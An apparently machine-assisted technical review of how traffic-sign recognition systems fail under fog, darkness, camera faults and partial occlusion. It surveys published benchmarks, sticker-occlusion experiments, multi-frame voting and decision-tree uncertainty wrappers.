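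Darkening lowered accuracy by a few per cent at most. Haze only slightly affected the neural network and the methods based on grey values or colours, but methods based on edges lost accuracy steadily as the haze thickened. Temel and colleagues attribute the network's performance to its ability to learn spatial patterns directly from the images, but say their haze results are hard to explain.

They also tried to make the classifiers more robust by adding training images. The first attempt added flipped copies of the clean images and lowered average accuracy by 6.8 per cent. Many signs aren't symmetrical, and a mirrored "no left turn" looks like "no right turn". The second added 3,080 real images with the artificial conditions applied, and average accuracy fell by 0.5 per cent. The third added the same number of driving-simulator images, also with artificial conditions, and accuracy rose in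 72 of the 84 combinations of method and condition. The average gain was 2.2 per cent for the neural network and between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent for the other methods.

Greater variety may explain the whole advantage of the simulated images over the real ones. The simulator supplied 220 different images of each type of sign, whereas the real images all came from 20 photographs of each type, which were already in the training set. The result therefore doesn't show that simulated signs are better training material than real ones. Accuracy in haze rose by 2.2 per cent on average, although the simulator images included no haze. Temel and colleagues point out that their haze contains blur and overexposure, which the simulator images did include. Training on one condition may therefore improve a classifier's accuracy in a related one, at least when the same software produces both.

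In a 2017 competition, entrants had to find signs as well as name them, in 5,733 real and simulated videos covering the same 12 conditions. The best entry first identified the condition in the video and then applied a matching correction, such as stronger contrast for haze and darkness. It reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32 over all test videos, so it missed about two thirds of the signs. Temel and colleagues report that severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average across the four best entries.

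Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, analysed the two best entries on the real videos alone. Severe conditions lowered precision by 29 per cent and recall by 68 per cent. These percentages are probably relative to the scores in clear conditions, which would explain why they look much worse than 0.17 and 0.28. For instance, a fall in recall from 0.41 to 0.13 is a drop of 0.28, or 68 per cent. In both analyses recall fell more than precision, so the systems of that time tended to miss signs in bad conditions more than to invent or misname them. The rain video of Mishra and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, so this doesn't hold for every system.

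### Why the studies rank conditions differently

Darkness barely reduced the accuracy of the classifiers tested in 2017, yet the unlit road had the lowest detection score of the three Indian videos in the table. Haze also reduced accuracy only slightly in the 2017 test, although the physics of fog predicts a severe loss of contrast. Differences in what each team did to the images explain most of these contradictions.

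One cause is that Temel and colleagues set the severity levels by eye, so level 5 of one condition needn't be as bad as level 5 of another. The settings they published for their videos show how unequal the levels are. Out-of-focus blur at level 5 has a radius of 10 pixels, which spreads each point over a disc as wide as the 20-pixel stop sign. Haze at level 5 covers the picture with an even grey layer that is 50 per cent opaque, with a denser patch around the farthest point of the road. Away from that patch, the layer by itself halves a sign's contrast. Real fog halves the contrast of a sign 46 m away when visibility is about 200 m, and leaves only a quarter of it when visibility is 100 m. The 2017 classifiers may have coped with haze because it was so thin over most of the signs.

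The grey layer also doesn't vary with distance. In real fog, a sign gains contrast as the car approaches, but under the layer it has the same contrast at 150 m as at 20 m. The test is therefore too easy for distant signs and too hard for near ones.

Artificial darkness also differs from real darkness in its noise. The software darkened videos recorded in good light, which weakened the noise along with the sign. Temel and colleagues then rescaled the brightness of each image before classification, which reversed most of the darkening, and they give this as the reason darkening reduced accuracy so little. A camera on a dark road records a noisier image from the start, and rescaling can't repair that. The results show that a classifier can tolerate a dimmed copy of a good image, which is much easier than reading a sign at night.

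The simulated rain may be too harsh, because the software drew drops across the whole scene and tinted it blue. It may also be too mild, because the software left out water on the windscreen and the reflections of lamps on a wet road, both of which trouble a real camera at night. The original Belgian videos came from cameras on the roof of a van, so they contain no windscreen. The simulated overexposure is also incomplete, because brightening a finished image turns its light areas white but doesn't add the veil of scattered light or the dark, backlit sign face that a low sun produces.

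The ranking of conditions also differs between tests on cropped signs and tests on whole scenes. A test on crops skips detection, so a condition that mainly keeps the detector from finding signs looks harmless. This fits Mishra and colleagues' observation that their system had more trouble detecting signs in the dark than classifying them. Blur lowers accuracy in both kinds of test because it removes detail that the classifier needs.

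Preprocessing can also change which conditions reduce accuracy most. Rescaling protected the 2017 classifiers from darkness, and the winner of the competition chose a different correction for each condition. A ranking of conditions therefore describes one system with its own corrections, and a carmaker can't assume that its recogniser will do worst in the same condition.

### Measurements that are missing

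None of these studies gives the error rate at a stated visibility in metres, or records the rainfall rate, the light falling on the sign or the sun's angle. The gap is widest for fog, because the only separate scores for it come from Temel and colleagues' simulated haze, which has no scale in metres.

The studies also count frames or crops instead of encounters with a sign. They don't report how often a car had read the sign correctly by the time it reached the reading distance. The share of failed frames isn't enough to calculate this, because neighbouring frames tend to fail together.

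The results also don't measure the most dangerous confusions, such as reading a 30 limit as 80. The 14 sign types in the Belgian tests include only one for speed limits, so the classifiers never had to distinguish a 30 from an 80. TS-1M has separate classes for different limits, but its published scores for small signs combine all classes, so they don't show whether a model misreads 30 as 80 more often when the sign is small.

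To fill the gap for fog, a team would have to drive past the same signs on clear and foggy days with a visibility meter beside the road. On each pass, the team would record the visibility, the distance at which the system first gave a stable reading, and the reading itself. The passes at 100 m visibility would then show directly how often the system had read the stop sign by the time the car was 46 m away.

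## How recognition fails when part of the sign is hidden

A branch hides part of a sign completely and leaves most of it sharp, whereas fog degrades the image of the whole sign. Correcting contrast or noise cannot recover the hidden part. The effect on recognition depends on how long that part stays hidden and whether the system needs it to distinguish the sign from similar ones.

### What hides a sign, and for how long

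*Cognition based recognition of partially occluded traffic signs* (Mannan, Javed and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes into natural (branches and leaves), incidental (a vehicle or pole), deliberate (stickers and writing) and degradation (fading and poor upkeep). Degradation weakens contrast without hiding any of the sign, so it falls outside partial occlusion as defined here. Snow on the sign face belongs with the natural causes.

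For a car, it matters more whether the obstruction lasts through the approach, which depends largely on how far the obstruction is from the sign. Suppose the sign stands 4 m to the side of the camera's path and a twig hangs 1 m in front of it. As the car approaches from 100 m to 46 m away, the twig shifts across the face by only 5 cm, so it covers the same digit in every frame. A branch 20 m in front of the sign that covers its centre when the car is 100 m away shifts by about 1.7 m over the same approach, more than twice the width of a 0.75 m sign. Snow and stickers on the face don't shift at all.

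Other vehicles block a sign only temporarily, but the sign sometimes comes into view too late. If the camera is 20 m directly behind a lorry 2.5 m wide, the lorry hides the middle of the sign until the car is 64 m from the sign. That still leaves time to read a stop sign by 46 m. If the gap is 10 m, the middle of the sign appears only at 32 m, which is too late.

Combining frames can therefore help with lorries and with branches far from the sign. It doesn't help with a twig close to the sign's face, which can produce the same wrong reading in every frame. A rule that requires the same reading in several frames will then accept the wrong one.

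Unlike an object in front of the sign, a hard-edged shadow doesn't block the camera's view. Within the shadow, the brightness ratio between digits and background stays the same, as it does with backlighting, so the image usually still contains the information needed to read the sign. However, the shadow's edge can look like a stroke, and a classifier that has seen few such shadows in training may treat it as part of the pictogram. The shadow barely moves during an approach of a few seconds but shifts within an hour, so a car may misread a sign in the morning that it reads correctly at noon.

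### Hidden area and hidden information

Speed-limit signs differ very little from each other. *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) describes a 60 km/h sign by five attributes: round, red, not crossed out, showing a number, and 60. An 80 km/h sign shares the first four.

The share of the face that is hidden is a poor guide to whether a sign can still be told apart from similar ones. On a round sign 75 cm wide, a red rim 7.5 cm thick makes up 36 per cent of the face. If the whole rim were hidden, a detector might have trouble finding the sign, but the number would still be readable. A strip 6 cm wide and 30 cm high takes up only 4 per cent of the face, but if it covers the left side of a digit, it hides the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3. The colour of the obstruction also matters. White snow can erase the left side of an 8, while a dark twig can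 close the gaps in a 3.

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, measured how much the placement of stickers affects classification accuracy. They put stickers on real signs and filmed the signs from a moving car, starting 50 m away. One set of stickers covered the parts the classifiers relied on most. Another covered slightly more of the sign but left those parts visible. The table gives average accuracy over the video frames.

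| Sign | Uncovered | About 18% covered, decisive parts hidden | About 24% covered, decisive parts visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.9% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Give way | 100% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 99.4% |

Bayzidi and colleagues tested only two networks on each sign (three for children crossing), so the exact percentages would vary with other networks and roads. But the gap between the two sets of stickers is far too large for such variation to explain. They attribute the 30 km/h result to the digit 3, the only feature that distinguishes that sign from the 20 and 80 signs. The stop sign has a unique shape and a word across its face, so a few stickers can't hide everything that identifies it.

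A sign's unique outline helps only if the classifier has learned to use it. The give-way sign is the only triangle in the German benchmark that points downwards, and a person would recognise it with its middle covered, yet accuracy on it fell to 2.6 per cent.

*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* offers a reason why classifiers may not learn this. The researchers traced each classification back through the network to the pixels that contributed most to it. The models relied mainly on all or part of the pictogram, and only sometimes on the border. For an Austrian sign that warns of wrong-way drivers, they used the two cars at the bottom, which were enough to distinguish it from the other 23 signs in the test, and almost nothing of the car and arrow above. A small branch across the bottom of this sign could therefore make it unrecognisable to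 the model, while a larger one across the top might do no harm. This method shows which pixels contributed to a result, but it doesn't prove that hiding them would change it. The sticker tests provide more direct evidence of that, though for other signs and networks.

Some measures of visibility try to take position into account. *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds* (2017) calculates a score for each viewpoint along the approach from laser scans of the road. It combines the hidden share of the sign's area with a second factor:

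1 − (distance from the centre of the hidden part to the centre of the sign) / (distance from the centre of the sign to its farthest corner)

This factor is 1 for a patch in the middle of the sign and close to 0 for a small patch at the edge. Calculating it for each viewpoint also shows whether the obstruction clears before the car reaches the reading distance. But on a 30 km/h sign the 3 and the 0 are equally far from the centre, so a patch over either gets the same value, although only the 3 distinguishes 30 from 80. A better measure would have to take the sign's content into account.

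### Accuracy against hidden area

Few studies have published accuracy at several levels of occlusion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an opaque rectangle to hide 20 to 90 per cent of each of 30 British signs. They asked four systems built on GPT-4o, a general 2024 model for images and text, to describe what each sign means. GPT-4o, prompted separately, then scored each description from 0 to 10 against a reference text.

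According to the published counts, 60 per cent of the descriptions scored above 7 when nothing was hidden. The share fell to 44 per cent with 20 per cent of the image hidden, 28 per cent with half hidden, and between 5 and 9 per cent with 70 per cent or more hidden. These figures combine all four systems, one of which did much worse than the rest. They are a poor guide to the accuracy of a dedicated sign classifier, since even descriptions of fully visible signs often scored low.

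In half of the altered images, the rectangle hiding part of the image had a random position. In the other half, it rose from the bottom edge, much as a vehicle in front would hide a sign. Scores fell more gradually when the rectangle rose from the bottom, because the most informative text and symbols tended to be near the top. On a no-stopping sign, for example, the hours "8–20" stayed visible until about 70 per cent of the image was hidden.

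Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman (2024), in *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*, come closer to testing whether networks can tell one speed limit from another. They used 11 classes of German speed-limit sign, including the sign that ends a limit, and pasted natural obstructions at random positions over 2,260 test images. They repeated this in seven bands, from 1–10 per cent hidden to 61–70 per cent. None of the four networks trained on occluded images exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in any band, perhaps because many of the signs were only a few pixels wide. Training on occluded images instead of clear ones raised the accuracy of one network, GoogLeNet, by 17 per cent in the most occluded band and lowered it by about 2 per cent in the least occluded.

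The accuracy of another network, ResNet50, jumped abruptly at 41–50 per cent hidden. Dineley and colleagues suspect that the random placement of the obstructions caused the jump. If so, accuracy depends on where the obstructions fall as well as how much they hide, even when averaged over thousands of images. Their percentages are also shares of the rectangle around the sign, and a round face fills only 79 per cent of that rectangle. An obstruction rated at 10 per cent can therefore hide almost 13 per cent of the face, or much less if it lies partly in a corner. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies define the hidden share in the same way.

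### From visible signs to real obstructions

Pasted rectangles and leaves may differ from real obstructions on the road. In *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) therefore tested networks on photographs of signs behind real obstructions. Volunteers took 5,746 pictures of city street signs, some fully visible and some partly hidden, covering 26 types. The number of pictures per type varied widely, so the team used only the 12 types with the most pictures and added images from a public collection.

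Gimaletdinova and colleagues first tested whether a network trained only on fully visible signs can recognise partly hidden ones. They trained YOLO11x, a recent network from a family of fast detectors, on 11,000 images of visible signs. It then identified 95 per cent of visible signs but only 64 per cent of partly hidden ones, and did particularly badly when more than 50 to 60 per cent of the sign was hidden. Two other networks trained on visible signs, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, identified 56 and 52 per cent of partly hidden signs. The researchers conclude that training on visible signs alone isn't enough.

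The YOLO11x result supports that conclusion better than the other two. EfficientNetB0 and ResNet had reached only 51 and 52 per cent in an earlier experiment, where just their last layer was retrained, so their low scores on hidden signs may partly reflect poor training. The paper gives no score on visible signs for comparison. The test may also have been very small, because the exact figures, 56.25 and 52.08 per cent, match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48. Larger tests could give the same percentages, but with 48 images the two networks would differ by only two correct answers.

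The team also tested whether artificial obstructions can replace real ones in training. They drew squares, stripes and other shapes over images of visible signs, then trained YOLO11x and a small network of their own on the altered images. Accuracy on signs with real obstructions ranged from 55 to 82 per cent, which they considered too low, so they recommend including photographs of real obstructions in the training data.

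This second answer is less certain. The 64 per cent that YOLO11x achieved without artificial obstructions falls within the range of 55 to 82 per cent, and the team doesn't report which network or setting produced which figure. Artificial obstructions may therefore have helped, hurt or made no difference. Squares and stripes are also crude imitations of leaves, and the team doesn't rule out that better ones would work.

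Training on the full dataset produced much higher scores, 96 per cent for the team's own network and 99 per cent for VGG16, an older standard design. The team presents these as results for partly hidden signs, but the dataset also contains visible signs and the paper gives no separate scores. The 12 types include only one speed limit, 40 km/h, so none of these networks was tested on telling a partly hidden 30 from an 80.

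### Why the network names a sign it cannot read

A person who sees "0" on a speed-limit sign with a leaf over the first digit will say the limit is unreadable. According to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), early neural networks for traffic signs mainly assigned each sign one label from a closed set. If that set has no "unreadable" label, the network has to output the label of a specific sign.

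It may also report high confidence in that name. A classifier usually turns its scores into percentages with this formula:

confidence in a class = exp(score of that class) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

A classifier with 43 classes might give a partly hidden sign a score of 6 for 30 km/h, 3 for 80 km/h and 0 for each of the other 41. Its softmax confidence in 30 km/h is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e³ + 41), or 87 per cent. Scores of 16, 13 and 10 would give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The confidence measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, so it can be high even when the image fits every class badly. A leaf that covers part of an 8 and makes it look like a 3 can produce such a lead.

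General models that answer in sentences have a related problem. Noe and colleagues rechecked the descriptions that had scored above 7, this time only for whether they meant the same as the reference text. With 70 per cent or more of the image hidden, 54 to 63 per cent of these descriptions failed, compared with 22 per cent when nothing was hidden. A human reader accepted 17 of 49 sampled answers that the second check had rejected, so not all of these failures were misreadings. The increase still suggests that a plausible answer deserves less trust when much of the sign is missing.

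One alternative is a separate readability classifier, such as the one by Lazar and colleagues. It identified about 90 per cent of unreadable signs, and 96 per cent of the signs it labelled unreadable were labelled correctly. Their classifier for how much of a sign is hidden did much worse at intermediate levels, identifying only 36 per cent of the signs that were 75 per cent hidden. Readability thus seems easier to judge than hidden area, and it is also more useful to the car. However, the unreadable class includes motion blur and weathering, so the 90 per cent may not hold for small obstructions over a single digit. General image-quality scores may also miss these obstructions, since a leaf in focus in front of a sign needn't make the image less sharp.

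### Chance and intent

In tests by Bayzidi and colleagues on images from the German benchmark, up to five stickers at random positions, covering up to 20 per cent of the sign, caused no significant drop in the average accuracy of 11 networks. Stickers that covered a similar area but were placed to do the most harm made most of the networks fail on most of the signs tested. Placements chosen against one network usually worked against the others too, which suggests that the weak points lie partly in the design of the signs. A deliberately cast shadow could exploit the same weak points.

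A threshold for natural occlusion that allowed "up to 20 per cent hidden" would therefore include both harmless cases and ones in which the system almost always fails. Accuracy averaged over random placements of the obstruction barely reflects the second group. If branches cover the decisive digit on 2 of every 100 partly hidden signs, average accuracy falls by only about 2 points, but cars may misread those two signs on every trip until someone cuts the branches back.

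A threshold would be more useful if it specified which parts of a sign must be visible at the reading distance, such as every digit of a speed limit or most of the outline of a stop sign. When those parts are hidden, the system should have to report that it can't read the sign. Lazar and colleagues propose leaving signs with hidden defining features out of their detection benchmarks, so that the scores measure the detector rather than how visible the signs are. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a permitted error rate has to include these signs because cars still drive past them.

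Testing with the obstruction in the worst possible position is too strict for natural occlusion, since no system can read a digit from the image when the strokes that distinguish it from other digits are hidden. Deliberate stickers need a separate requirement, because someone who chooses the position can make a rare failure happen every time. For natural occlusion, the error rate depends on how often branches, snow and vehicles hide each part of a sign. Placing obstructions at random doesn't reproduce this pattern well, as vehicles tend to hide signs from below and branches from above or the side. Dineley and colleagues cite a field survey in which about 2.3 per cent of highway signs were damaged badly enough to need replacing, but that figure doesn't show how many undamaged signs are hidden by branches.

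## Remedies: training data, several frames and uncertainty estimates

Better software can often read a sign that fog has made pale, but not a digit hidden by a branch. In the second case, the system has to wait for a clearer view or report that the speed limit is unknown. Carmakers need remedies for both cases, and a remedy for one may be useless or harmful in the other.

### Training on degraded images

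Adding foggy, dark and blurred images to the training set helps a classifier recognise signs in bad conditions, but the gains vary widely. Simple classifiers trained with simulated weather improved by about 2 per cent, while Gray and colleagues nearly doubled the detection score by adding real glare images.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues trained a network on 522 recorded approaches to German signs, to which they added nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. Adding each defect at three intensities produced 409,440 training images. On other signs with a realistic mix of the same defects, the network named 91.7 per cent of the images correctly, so it still misread about one in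 twelve despite having trained on every defect in the test. The study didn't compare it with a network trained only on clean images, so it doesn't show how much the extra training helped.

Training can make a network less confident when a digit is hidden, though it can't teach the network to read that digit. Suppose a leaf makes a 30 and an 80 look identical, and the training set contains four such 30 signs for every such 80. The usual training method rewards confidences that match these proportions, so the network learns to give 30 a confidence of 80 per cent. It still misreads every 80 hidden in this way, but it no longer reports 30 with near certainty. This only works if the training set includes signs obstructed in this way, with roughly the same ratio of 30s to 80s as on the road.

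### Restoring the image before classification

Restoration software is designed to make a degraded image clear before it reaches the classifier. Fog is the easiest case because it changes slowly and mainly lowers contrast, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings. One method in the survey uses brightness and colour saturation to estimate how far away each part of the scene is, since haze makes distant objects brighter and paler. It then uses the distance to calculate t, the share of light that gets through the fog, and reverses the fog equation to estimate the clear image.

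The white face of a speed-limit sign is also bright and pale, so a method of this kind could mistake it for thick haze. But a moderate error in t does little harm to the restored image of a sign, because the whole face is at the same distance. The stop sign seen from 46 m in fog with 100 m of visibility has letters at 0.95 and a face at 0.80, and the true t is 0.25. If the software assumes 0.35, it restores the letters and face to 0.86 and 0.43. The ratio is then 2:1 instead of its original 4:1, but the letters are still clearly brighter than the face.

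Dividing by t amplifies the noise along with the contrast, so restoration helps most when the classifier was trained only on clear images. A classifier trained on fog may identify the pale sign without restoration. At 156 m, the noise is stronger than the contrast, so the restored image has high contrast but shows mostly noise.

Rain and snow are harder to remove because they change from frame to frame and from one part of the image to another. Some networks remove rain streaks in several passes, and one method for raindrops finds the drops and then repairs the image there. If a drop is opaque, the repair can only be a guess based on the surroundings.

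Generative methods make guesses more convincing. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), a review of image restoration for transport, covers networks for single kinds of weather and newer "all-in-one" networks for several. Some of the dehazing methods are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces a clear image and a second scores how real it looks. A sharp 3 and a sharp 8 look equally real, so this score alone does not train the first network to produce the correct digit. Engineers should therefore compare restoration methods by how many signs the classifier misreads afterwards, rather than by how good the images look.

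### Several frames and shared errors

Combining frames can reduce errors a great deal if the errors are independent. Suppose a classifier misreads 5 per cent of single frames and the system takes a majority vote over three. The vote can only go wrong if at least two frames are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7 per cent, a seventh of the original rate. With 15 independent frames, a wrong majority would occur about twice in ten million approaches.

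If fog or a branch spoils all the frames alike, the error rate stays near 5 per cent however many frames the system combines. Most roads will lie between the two cases. Suppose the single-frame error is again 5 per cent, but now 4 per cent of approaches have an obstruction that makes every frame wrong. The other approaches have random errors in about 1 per cent of their frames. Voting over three frames removes nearly all the random errors but lowers the overall rate only from 5 to about 4.03 per cent.

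Groß and colleagues measured how far real sequences are from independence, using images from the German benchmark. The benchmark's training collection contains 1,307 approaches of 29 or 30 frames each, of which they kept 392 for testing. They used German weather records and street locations to make 28 versions of each approach, with different weather and other defects. From each version they took ten consecutive frames, starting at a random point. After each frame, the system chose the sign name it had predicted most often so far, or the most recent one in a tie.

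Single frames had an error rate of 7.89 per cent. A majority vote across frames lowered this to 5.57 per cent on average over all ten positions, and to 3.69 per cent at the tenth frame, where the error was still falling. Some of the fall occurred because the sign grows larger in the image as the vehicle approaches. If errors in the ten frames had been independent, the vote would have produced a wrong majority or a tie in about 1 approach in 1,800, but the system was wrong in about 1 in 27. Groß and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during an approach and repeatedly cause the same mistake.

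Frames taken farther apart should share fewer of these causes. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, consecutive frames are less than half a metre apart, so ten of them show almost the same view. Ten frames spread over the approach from 100 m to 46 m would differ much more.

### Thirteen camera failures

Camera defects also affect several frames in succession. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 such defects on German, Belgian and Italian sign images. The defects included blur, dirt, rain, ice and condensation on the lens, a broken lens, dead pixels, wrong brightness and several faults in the camera's processing. Varying their strength and pattern produced 103 versions of each image collection.

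The team compared three networks (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) on single frames and on windows of three frames. For the windows, they passed each network's full list of class probabilities for all three frames to a second classifier trained to combine them. This keeps more information than a majority vote would, so one very clear reading of 30 can outweigh two doubtful readings of 80.

| Method, on undamaged images | German | Belgian | Italian |
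|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network, one frame | 99.35% | 99.72% | 96.03% |
| Best pair of networks, one frame | 100% | 99.88% | 99.48% |
| Best method with three frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some faults considerably lowered accuracy on single frames. Even banding, a fairly mild fault that draws lines across the image, lowered the best network's accuracy by 3.1 to 4.7 points on the German signs. With three frames, one network reached 100 per cent on the German signs despite blur, condensation, dead pixels, dirt, colour fringes (chromatic aberration) or missing demosaicing, the step that turns raw sensor values into a full-colour picture. On the Belgian and Italian signs, one network with three frames was fully robust only to colour fringes.

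Ice, a broken lens, extreme brightness and noise remained difficult for every method. Images at the extremes of brightness were almost black or almost white, and Atif and colleagues note that people might not recognise those signs either. Adding more networks to the three-frame window helped with some failures and made others worse. Different networks trained for the same task tend to fail on the same images, so another network provides a less independent check than it seems to.

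The parts of the image a network relied on also affected its robustness. Atif and colleagues used LIME, a tool that highlights the areas that contributed most to a reading. AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, relied on features scattered over the sign, whereas InceptionV3 relied on a few close together. A scratch can cover such a cluster completely, which probably explains why InceptionV3 never came first on damaged German signs.

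These results are too favourable to serve as error rates for a car. For each failure, the study reports the network and combining method that did best, but a carmaker has to choose one system before knowing which failure will occur. The researchers also grouped all signs into nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, and the German collection had only eight of them. Most of its speed limits must therefore share a category, so confusing a 30 with an 80 would usually not count as an error. Each Belgian "window" consists of three pictures taken by different cameras at the same moment, so the windows test several viewpoints rather than several moments.

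### Uncertainty wrappers

If a remedy can't prevent an error, the system can still estimate how likely one is. The classifier's own confidence is a poor estimate, because a partly hidden sign can get a high score. An uncertainty wrapper is separate software around the classifier that estimates the risk of error from the conditions in which the camera took the image. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, only a record of which past readings were right.

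*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how engineers build a decision-tree-based uncertainty estimator. They first list quality factors, which are conditions that may make a reading less reliable, such as rain or a dirty lens. The car must be able to measure each factor while driving, for instance with a rain sensor or a network trained to recognise rain in images.

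Engineers then run the classifier on a large set of labelled images and record each image's quality factors and whether the classifier read the sign correctly. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. The tree might first separate rain from dry weather, then split the rainy images by whether the sign is large or small. The algorithm chooses each split so that the resulting groups differ as much as possible in how often the classifier was wrong.

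Next, the engineers count the errors in each group on new images that represent the intended driving conditions. From this count they calculate an upper limit that the true error rate will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. They use this limit rather than the observed rate because a small group may have few errors by chance. If the classifier misread 30 of 1,000 images in a group, the observed rate is 3 per cent, and the upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 5 per cent. With 6 errors in 200 images, the observed rate is the same, but the limit rises to about 9 per cent. Splitting the conditions into many fine groups therefore makes the limits looser, because each group has fewer images.

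These counts apply only to the conditions for which the engineers collected images. A second part of the wrapper, the scope model, checks whether the car is within those conditions. For a classifier trained on German signs, it might use satellite positioning to check that the car is in Germany, or measure how similar the current data are to the data used in development. The wrapper combines the risk of being out of scope with the error limit for the current group and attaches the result to the reading.

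The wrapper is quick and easy to inspect. An engineer can follow one path through the tree and see that the estimate was high because, for example, it was raining and the sign was small. But the wrapper can only react to factors that somebody chose to measure. If the list includes fog and dirt but not branches, the wrapper will put a sign with a twig across its first digit in a low-risk group when the weather is clear. It will do the same with a sign in fog if the fog sensor fails to detect the fog.

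### Estimating uncertainty over several frames

The ordinary wrapper estimates uncertainty for each frame separately, but the car acts on a reading that combines many frames. The combined reading needs its own uncertainty estimate, and simple formulas for it can be badly wrong. If three frames each have an uncertainty of 5 per cent, multiplying them gives 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. This assumes the errors are independent, which Groß and colleagues found to be far from true. Taking the lowest of the three values avoids this assumption but favours overconfident frames. Taking the highest is cautious but loses most of the benefit of having several frames.

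Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree four facts about the sequence: the share of frames that agree with the current reading, the number of frames so far, the number of different readings, and the summed certainty of the frames that agree. They trained the tree on one set of approaches, calculated the error limits on a second set at 99.9 per cent confidence, and tested the result on a third.

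The comparison of the methods used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, counted as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct reading. A lower score is better. The comparison also measured how much of each score was due to overconfidence, meaning a stated risk lower than the observed one.

| Method | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
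|---|---|---|
| Single frames, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Majority vote, estimate for the latest frame only | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Majority vote, estimates multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Majority vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Majority vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Majority vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

A system that assigned the vote's average error rate, 5.57 per cent, to every reading regardless of conditions would score 0.0526. The highest-estimate method does worse than this baseline, and the other simple methods do only slightly better. The time-series wrapper improves on the baseline by about a third. Multiplication has a respectable score but is by far the most overconfident method, so the overall score alone is a poor guide to safety.

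The time-series wrapper's safest group contained 65.9 per cent of the cases, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 0.72 per cent. To reach a limit that low at 99.9 per cent confidence, a group needs at least about 960 calibration images without an error. The safest group contained almost twice as many cases as that of the ordinary single-frame wrapper, and its limit was less than half as high.

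The guarantee is weaker than "99.9 per cent" suggests. The calibration images include ten frames from each approach and 28 altered versions of each approach, so hundreds of images in one group may show only a few physical signs. If the calculation treats every image as independent, as the usual formulas do, the real confidence is lower. The wrapper showed no overconfidence on previously unseen test signs, but these had the same artificial defects as the calibration signs. All the test data was within the intended scope, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope model, so the study doesn't test the check for unfamiliar conditions.

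Agreement between frames is a strong sign of a correct reading only if errors vary from frame to frame. Of the four facts used in the study, the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty were the most useful, and together they did as well as all four. A twig that makes an 80 look like a 30 in every frame produces perfect agreement, so it would lower the estimated risk. The nine defects included dirt on the sign but no branches, so the calibration couldn't correct for this.

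### Hard boundaries in the decision tree

A decision tree puts every situation into exactly one group, so the uncertainty estimate can jump at the boundary between groups. If the tree splits at a distance of 15 m, objects at 14.9 m and 15.1 m may get very different estimates, although the classifier's reliability has hardly changed. Gerber and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the estimates statistically wrong, since each is a limit on the average for its group. But the jumps are unintuitive, and when an object is near a boundary, small measurement errors could make the car alternate between accepting and rejecting its classification.

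A 2022 study tested five softer alternatives to a single decision tree with hard splits: random forests, fuzzy trees, soft trees, and forests of fuzzy or soft trees. A random forest averages many trees that split at different points. Fuzzy and soft trees let a situation belong partly to both sides of a split and average the estimates of all the groups it reaches. The study used a pedestrian-detection task in a driving simulator, with 1.2 million cases for training and about 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation.

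| Method | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Forest of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five made the estimates smoother but heavily overconfident. A likely reason is that a blended estimate is no longer based on the errors counted in a single group of situations. The random forest had a slightly better overall score than the ordinary tree, but about half of that score came from understating the risk. Fuzzy and soft trees also need more computing time, because the number of paths to follow can double with each level.

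Gerber and colleagues call the choice a trade-off and make no general recommendation. For a safety function, the ordinary tree seems better, because an uncertainty estimate that jumps but is high enough on average is less dangerous than a smooth one that is too low. However, the experiment used simulated pedestrians, so the differences may not be equally large for traffic signs.

### Detectors for the classifier's own errors

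A car on the road doesn't have the correct answer to check its readings against, so it can detect errors only indirectly. It can compare a reading with another sensor or a map, check it against known rules, look for sudden changes over time, or monitor what happens inside the network. Hacker and Seewig (2023) built an error detector specifically for traffic-sign recognition. They started from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as limited robustness, and looked for the errors that these weaknesses cause.

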